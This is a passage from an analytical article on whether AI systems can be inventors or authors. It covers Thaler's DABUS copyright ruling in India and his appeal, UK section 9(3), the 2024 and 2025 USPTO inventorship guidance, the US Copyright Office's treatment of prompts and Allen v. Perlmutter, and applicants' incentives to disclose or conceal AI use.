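Thaler argued that DABUS could be an author under India's Copyright Act. "Person" in Indian statutes can include a company, and a company can be the author of a film as its producer, so he thought the Act already accepted authors who aren't human.

Pandit replied that a company is already a legal person before the Copyright Act applies to it, and can own property, sign contracts and sue. The same is true of Hindu idols, which Indian law treats as legal persons for some purposes and which a human may represent in court. Thaler's side had raised the comparison with idols but didn't press it. By the end, Thaler accepted that DABUS was not a legal person and could not own, transfer or enforce a copyright.

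Thaler also relied on a minister's statement to Parliament in February 2024 that existing law was "well-equipped" to protect AI-generated works. Pandit thought this meant only that clause (vi) was sufficient. The statement also refers to works "created by legal persons", which supports Pandit's position more than Thaler's.

The only remaining candidate was Thaler, who had built and configured the system, supplied the photographs, chosen the words, written the descriptions and started the process. Nobody else had done any of this. Pandit held that these acts together made him the person who caused the picture to be created. Owning or designing the system would not have been enough, because the person must have a connection with the particular work. As in Switzerland, Thaler had described his contribution to show that the machine deserved the credit, but his account qualified him instead.

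Pandit drew support from *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*, an American case in which a consultant on the film *Malcolm X* failed to prove he was a co-author. The court looked for the "mastermind" behind the work. Nanda and Subramanian object that starting a process doesn't give someone creative control over its output. They are right about the American case, because a mastermind would have some idea of what the picture would look like.

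But Pandit said his conclusion rested only on the Indian clause, and the clause's word, "causes", is looser than "controls". Elsewhere in the order, though, he departs from that wording and asks who "exercised such creative control" that the work can fairly be regarded as theirs. A later applicant can't easily tell whether control is a requirement.

The uncertainty matters more for other people than for Thaler. MLex's *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users* suggests that the author may be harder to identify when somebody uses a commercial tool. A person who types one sentence into an image generator didn't build it, train it or supply any photographs, and the company that built and trained it doesn't know about the picture.

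### The offer he turned down

Under the Indian Act, the author is normally the first owner of the copyright. Anyone else has to fit an exception, such as the one for employers, or produce a signed transfer. DABUS wasn't an employee and couldn't sign anything, so Thaler had no way to claim ownership if DABUS was the author. If he were the author himself, he wouldn't need an exception or a transfer.

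At the hearing on 24 June 2026, Pandit gave Thaler the chance to make that change, but he declined. He offered instead to be listed as the author if the register or the certificate also recorded that DABUS had generated the work. Pandit treated this as a condition and not a correction. Thaler hadn't filed an amended form, and the Registrar said he couldn't rewrite the application for Thaler.

So Thaler was offered something very close to a registered copyright in his own name. The offer wasn't quite a promise, because in June Pandit hadn't yet ruled that the picture was original. But the August order leaves no obvious objection to an application that names Thaler as both author and owner. If Pandit is right about the law, Thaler may already own the copyright, since copyright doesn't depend on registration.

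Thaler argued to the Registrar that the register should show how the picture was really made, applying to artists the argument about honest credit from the patent cases.

There was probably a tactical reason too. In April Thaler's lawyer Chirag Ahluwalia told ThePrint that the case "squarely raises the question" of whether a system like DABUS can be identified as an author. An application in Thaler's name alone wouldn't have raised it.

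In *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works*, Abbott (2026) welcomed the finding on originality and attributed the rejection to "a separate procedural issue". He said his side had proposed naming Thaler while explaining that the work was AI-generated. That matches the order, but it leaves out that Pandit would have let Thaler change the name without any explanation attached. Calling the issue procedural also understates the ruling that a machine can't be the author, which is a matter of substance.

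The two sides' positions were close. Pandit ruled out any remark that would give DABUS legal status, but he left open whether the register could include a neutral note identifying it as the technology Thaler used. Thaler could have put his own name on the form and asked for the note separately. Nanda and Subramanian would like the register to include such information because the public relies on it.

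### The appeal

The order doesn't prevent Thaler from applying again with the right name on the form, although Intepat points out that it doesn't specify the procedure. A fresh application looks like the simplest way to get a registration, but he appealed instead.

Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*, reports that Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice in *Stephen Thaler v. Registrar of Copyrights* on 26 November 2026. This means he asked the Registrar to respond. It doesn't indicate his view of the case. The next hearing is in March 2027.

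It isn't entirely clear what Thaler now wants. Thyagarajan presents the appeal as a challenge to the ruling that an AI can't be an author, but Abbott had said in September that the planned appeal would seek to have Thaler recognised as "the author and producer". "Producer" is a strange word here, since the Indian Act uses it for films and sound recordings. If Abbott's description still holds, Thaler is asking for roughly what he turned down in June, plus the acknowledgement of DABUS.

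Depending on which version he argues, the court may have to decide:

- whether an applicant can enter a machine as the author under clause (vi);
- whether Pandit should have accepted the fallback as a valid amendment;
- whether the register may mention DABUS at all;
- how much somebody must do to "cause" a work to be created.

Originality could also come up again, but Thaler won on that point, so someone else would have to reopen it. Kaurav could avoid most of these questions by holding that the form could be refused simply because it named DABUS. For anyone else who makes pictures with AI in India, the useful part of a judgment would be an explanation of what "causes" means.

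Thaler has a separate patent appeal before the same court. According to Bar and Bench's *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law?*, he argues there that Indian patent law doesn't require an inventor to be a natural person. Clause (vi) won't help him in that appeal because it applies only to copyright.

### The British version

The British copyright rule that Thaler cited in his patent case is section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. It applies only to works with no human author, and treats whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Thaler's insistence that nobody made the picture, which lost him his American case, would therefore help him under this rule.

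He would have trouble testing this, though, because Britain has no copyright register and so no official who could refuse him. He would have to find someone who had copied the picture and sue them.

He would also have to show that the picture was original. British courts ask whether a work is the author's "own intellectual creation", meaning it must reflect free and creative choices. Lord Justice Arnold, one of the judges who ruled against Thaler in the patent case, confirmed this test in a 2023 copyright case about trading software. A work with no human author seems unlikely to pass. Section 9(3) designates a person as the author, but that person may have made no creative choices, so the section could assign authors to works that copyright doesn't protect.

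A British court could get around this by doing what Pandit did, judging the picture mainly by its form and asking separately who the author is, but it would have to relax the test. The best-known decision on section 9(3) doesn't help much, because the case involved plenty of human choice. In 2006 the future Lord Kitchin held that the author of the images in a pool video game was its designer, not the player. The designer had decided what the balls and the table looked like.

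The government would prefer to get rid of the rule. It consulted on AI and copyright from December 2024 to February 2025 and published the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March. Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* explains that the consultation found section 9(3) uncertain and not much relied upon. (Mondaq adds that no other country has such a provision, which overlooks India.)

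Accounts differ slightly on how firmly the UK government favours abolition. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* reports that the government supports it. The IPKat blog's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* describes a plan to keep the section under review "with a preference to remove the provision", and Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) expects the government to gather more information first. These accounts are compatible, since a government can favour repeal without having decided on it.

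In *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, the chair of the House of Commons committee that covers the creative industries complained that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. She didn't ask about section 9(3), which apparently remains in force. If Parliament repeals the section, the IPKat expects purely AI-generated works to lose protection, while AI-assisted works could keep it. Thaler would then need to show that he had made creative choices in the picture himself.

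## What do the rules now ask of people who invent or create with AI?

In the United States, someone who invents with AI must have conceived the invention, and someone who creates with AI can register only the human part of the work. The American patent and copyright offices worked out these rules partly in response to Thaler's cases. The German and European rulings seem to require less of an inventor. But patent offices rarely check what the named inventor did, so people who don't disclose their use of AI usually get further with their applications than Thaler did.

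### The American patent guidance of 2024

*Thaler v. Vidal* left open how much a person has to contribute to an invention made with AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to publish guidance on this within 120 days, and the USPTO did so on 13 February 2024. The office accepted that an AI system may do things that would count as inventing if a human did them. It told examiners to look only at what people had contributed.

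To measure this, it borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about joint inventors. Courts use the "Pannu factors" to decide which members of a team belong on a patent. Each person must:

- contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice, which usually means making it work;
- contribute something that isn't trivial compared with the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors.

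The office applied the factors even to one person working alone with an AI. That person had to contribute significantly to each of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers.

Under the guidance, giving an AI a problem, or owning or overseeing the system, was not enough to make someone an inventor. Carefully constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be enough, as might designing or training an AI to solve a specific problem. Recognising that an output was an invention was not necessarily enough, especially if any skilled person could see its use.

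The office took some of this from cases about human inventors. In one, a man noticed a problem with attaching the cord of a dog's harness to the dog's toes, but someone else suggested how to solve it. The court held that the man wasn't the sole inventor.

Thaler would have had a weak case under this guidance, since owning DABUS and giving it general training would have been given little weight. The Swiss court later gave him some credit for recognising the inventions, though the American office considered that kind of recognition weak evidence.

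According to WilmerHale (2024), the office also published two worked examples, one about a transaxle for a remote-controlled car and one about a cancer drug. In both, people who used AI could still be inventors if they contributed significantly and appreciated what they had invented.

Troutman Pepper (2024) argued that the guidance had raised the standard for people working alone, who previously only had to conceive the invention but now also had to satisfy the Pannu factors. I doubt this mattered much in practice, since anyone who has conceived a whole invention has contributed to it significantly.

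The guidance may even have lowered the standard, because a person who conceived half of an invention and got the rest from an AI could also meet it.

### The replacement of November 2025

On 28 November 2025 the USPTO's new director, John Squires, withdrew all of this. The *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that the Pannu factors only determine which of several people count as joint inventors. An AI isn't a person, so the question of joint inventorship doesn't arise when one person invents with its help. If several people are involved, the factors still apply among them.

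The office now uses the ordinary test of conception for every invention. The inventor must have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and must have known every feature in the claim. The notice compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. They may "generate ideas", but they remain tools of the human who conceived the invention.

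Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions. They think that only the administration has changed, not the law, and that the new director wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

The new test is probably more lenient in practice, though it looks stricter for someone working alone, who now needs the complete idea rather than just a significant share of it. The office dropped its warnings about prompting, owning and recognising, and it starts by assuming that a human conceived the invention and used AI as a tool.

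That assumption is the weak point, because the notice doesn't explain what an examiner should do if the AI supplied the complete idea and the person only read it. A person who learns of an invention from a colleague isn't its inventor, even though the idea is now in their mind. It is unclear whether the same applies when the idea comes from an AI.

The notice comes closest to an answer in a passage on plant patents. The inventor of a new plant variety must have both helped to create it and appreciated that it was unique. If courts took the same approach to other inventions, recognising a good AI output wouldn't be enough to make someone its inventor.

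A US patent applicant can often rely on the date of an earlier foreign application if the two applications have an inventor in common. The US patent office won't accept this if the foreign application names an AI as the only inventor, so a company that obtained a South African patent the way Thaler did couldn't use the date of that application in the United States. If the foreign application names both a person and an AI, the US application must list only the person.

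Neither version of the guidance binds the courts, so a judge could invalidate a patent that the office granted under its more relaxed approach.

### What the Copyright Office protects

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) followed a public consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether copyright covers what AI produces. Mayer Brown notes that the report, published in January 2025, refers to Thaler's case throughout. The Office concluded that existing law was adequate and that it had to judge each work individually. It treats the main kinds of human contribution differently:

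- **Prompts** aren't enough by themselves. The Office regards them as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and thinks users can't control or predict the results well enough.
- **A person's own material** stays protected if people can still perceive it in the output. An artist who gives the system a drawing keeps the copyright in whatever remains visible of it.
- **Selection, arrangement and editing** can earn protection if they are creative. Somebody who arranges AI images into a comic book may own the arrangement without owning the images.

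Using AI to assist human creativity, rather than replace it, doesn't affect a work's protection. The Office based its conclusion about prompts on the technology then generally available, so it might reach a different conclusion about a generator that followed detailed instructions closely.

Applicants to the US Copyright Office have to exclude AI-generated material from their claim if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and a brief description of that material is enough. By January 2026, the Office had registered thousands of works that people made using AI.

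### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen is testing the rule on prompts. According to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, Allen used Midjourney, an image generator, to make a picture called "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won an award at the Colorado State Fair. Unlike Thaler, Allen says he is the author.

Allen applied to register the picture on 21 September 2022. He named himself as the sole author and didn't mention AI, but the picture had been in the national news, and the U.S. Copyright Office asked how he had made it. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives his account. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney produced four images each time. He chose one, asked for variations on it and picked his favourite. He then fixed details in Photoshop and increased the resolution.

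The examiner accepted that Allen's edits added some creative authorship, and offered to consider registering them if he gave up his claim to the underlying image. Allen refused and, after two failed requests for reconsideration, sued in Colorado in September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* (2024) reports that he later hired the lawyer who was representing Thaler.

The Office compares Allen to a client who commissions a work. In one case it cites, a woman told programmers what her company needed from a piece of software. In another, a builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. Neither counted as an author. But a man who told a printer in specific detail how to combine a set of maps could count as one, because the printer only had to carry out his instructions.

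The Office argues that Midjourney is unlike that printer because it starts from random noise and its training data determines much of what the picture looks like. The Office also uses the number of prompts against Allen, reasoning that someone who controlled the result wouldn't have needed hundreds of attempts.

The number of prompts is weaker evidence than either side suggests. Photographers also take hundreds of shots to get one they like, and they are still considered authors. It would be more useful to compare the final picture with the prompts to see which details Allen had asked for. But he refused to give the Office his prompts and described them only in general terms.

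The commissioning cases are also limited because in each of them somebody else, such as the programmer, was the author, so the court was choosing between people. If Allen isn't the author of the Midjourney image, nobody is. The patent office abandoned the Pannu factors for a similar reason. Still, a 1989 Supreme Court case gives the Copyright Office broader support, describing the author as generally the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression.

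The Office also rejects the idea that Allen could adopt as his own an image he hadn't created. Thaler's petition had suggested something similar, that an artist might adopt an accident caused by a clap of thunder.

McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May, and no report of a decision had emerged by early December. The judge could hold that the Office was entitled to insist that Allen limit his claim, without settling the question of prompts.

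*A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a newer legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick. Its creator used seven prompts. If 624 prompts don't make Allen an author, seven are unlikely to be enough under the same rule, unless the creator added something else.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's government has been working towards legislation since its Intellectual Property Strategic Program of 2025. Lawmakers could specify how much a person must contribute to an invention made with AI, which would help most applicants. To protect inventions that no human made, they would have to create a right that the Intellectual Property High Court says doesn't exist, and decide who gets it and how long it lasts.

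South Korea has surveyed the public. Surveys can show which rules people would accept, but not whether patents on machine inventions would encourage innovation, which Thaler and the Seoul court disagree about.

### A chemist and forty coatings

Suppose a chemist wants a coating that stops ice from sticking to aircraft wings. She describes the problem to a general-purpose AI model, which generates forty formulas. She picks one, makes it without changes, and confirms in the laboratory that it works. Is she the inventor?

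She would have had a difficult case under the American guidance of 2024, because she had only posed a problem and recognised a good answer. Her best argument would have been that she ran the experiment. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, courts sometimes hold that nobody has conceived an invention until a test succeeds, and under the guidance the person who ran the test might qualify as an inventor. This argument would have been weaker if the model had already predicted correctly how the coating would perform.

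Under the 2025 guidance, she must have conceived the coating. She had only a goal when she wrote the prompt. After the test she had a specific, settled idea, but the formula came from the model. She could argue that the model was a tool and that inventors have always been free to use ideas from elsewhere.

A competitor would probably respond by citing *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), one of the cases the patent office based its test on. A drug company had the idea of using AZT to treat HIV, and government scientists tested the drug. The court held that confirming it worked didn't make the scientists inventors on most of the patents in dispute. The chemist also confirmed an idea that wasn't hers, though it came from an AI rather than a person. The patent office would probably accept her as the inventor without question, but a court that saw the full record might not.

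In Germany, she would very likely be the inventor. Her contribution only needs to have significantly influenced the result. She started the search, chose among the results and checked one of them. The main doubt is whether her choice mattered. If all forty formulas would have worked equally well, picking one didn't influence the result much.

She should also succeed at the European Patent Office, because she seems to have made the "causal contribution" that the appeal board mentioned in T 0528/25. The office won't investigate if she enters only her own name on the form, but she will face the same objection as Thaler if she attaches a statement that the model conceived the coating.

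Her position in the United States would be stronger if the first formula cracked in the cold and she worked out that a different solvent would prevent this. She would then have supplied part of the solution, and the finished formula would be one the model never suggested. A company that wants a secure American patent therefore has good reason to record what its chemists change in a model's formula, and perhaps to ask them to make changes.

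### An algorithm nobody had in mind

The chemist is hypothetical, but people have documented AI systems producing technical results that nobody had thought of. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a new way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. The method uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than an approach based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

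AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and modify programs, and an automatic evaluator to score them. Researchers chose the problem and how to score the answers, but according to Google, the system came up with the method. Anyone can check with algebra that the method works, which makes it better evidence than the DABUS inventions, although outsiders still depend largely on Google's account of how it arose.

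Patent law generally doesn't protect pure mathematics, so nobody needs to decide who invented this method. But a similar search could produce something patentable, such as a circuit or an alloy. The researchers would have had a goal and a way to recognise success, but not the "particular solution" that the American test requires. A German court would probably accept them as inventors, because choosing the problem and building the evaluator would have significantly influenced the result.

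AI can now produce an invention that no human conceived, as US patent law defines conception, even though people were heavily involved. One can think the law needs an answer for such cases without believing Thaler's account of DABUS.

### The incentive to keep quiet

Thaler lost largely because he disclosed the AI's role, which other applicants can leave out. If the chemist's employer names her as the inventor and doesn't mention the model, most patent offices will ask nothing further. The 2025 American notice repeats the presumption that the named inventors are the real ones and doesn't require applicants to report the use of AI.

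American copyright applicants must disclose AI-generated material, but the Copyright Office depends on their honesty. It examines about half a million applications a year. Allen's application might well have succeeded if his picture had been less famous.

Keeping quiet isn't always dishonest. The chemist may sincerely believe that she is the inventor, and the law is unclear enough to make that belief reasonable. Signing the form is a bigger problem for someone who knows that no human contributed anything significant.

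In the United States, that person faces the criminal penalties that worried Thaler and may also lose the patent. If the owner sues a competitor, the competitor can demand laboratory notebooks and records of prompts. Owners can often correct an honest mistake in naming the inventor. But as the patent office noted in 2024, they can't name someone else if no human contributed enough, so the whole patent could be invalid.

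Few patents reach court, and those that do tend to be valuable. So the risk is small for most applicants but serious for a company whose main product depends on one patent. Such a company would be wise to make sure its scientists really contribute.

The risk seems lower in Germany and Britain, where it is hard to see who could challenge a patent for leaving out a machine.

Copyright owners who conceal AI material can lose their registration. The Copyright Office cites a 2023 case from New Mexico in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work. Such an owner could still have a copyright in the parts they made themselves, but would have trouble suing over them without a valid registration.

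Most people who would otherwise have to admit that a machine did everything are probably better off concealing it. A rule requiring disclosure, which the English judge in Thaler's last case thought worth considering, wouldn't change this by itself. If applicants lose the patent by answering honestly, the rule will mainly affect those who are already honest. The German approach gives applicants less reason to hide anything, because they can record what the machine did and still name a person as the inventor.
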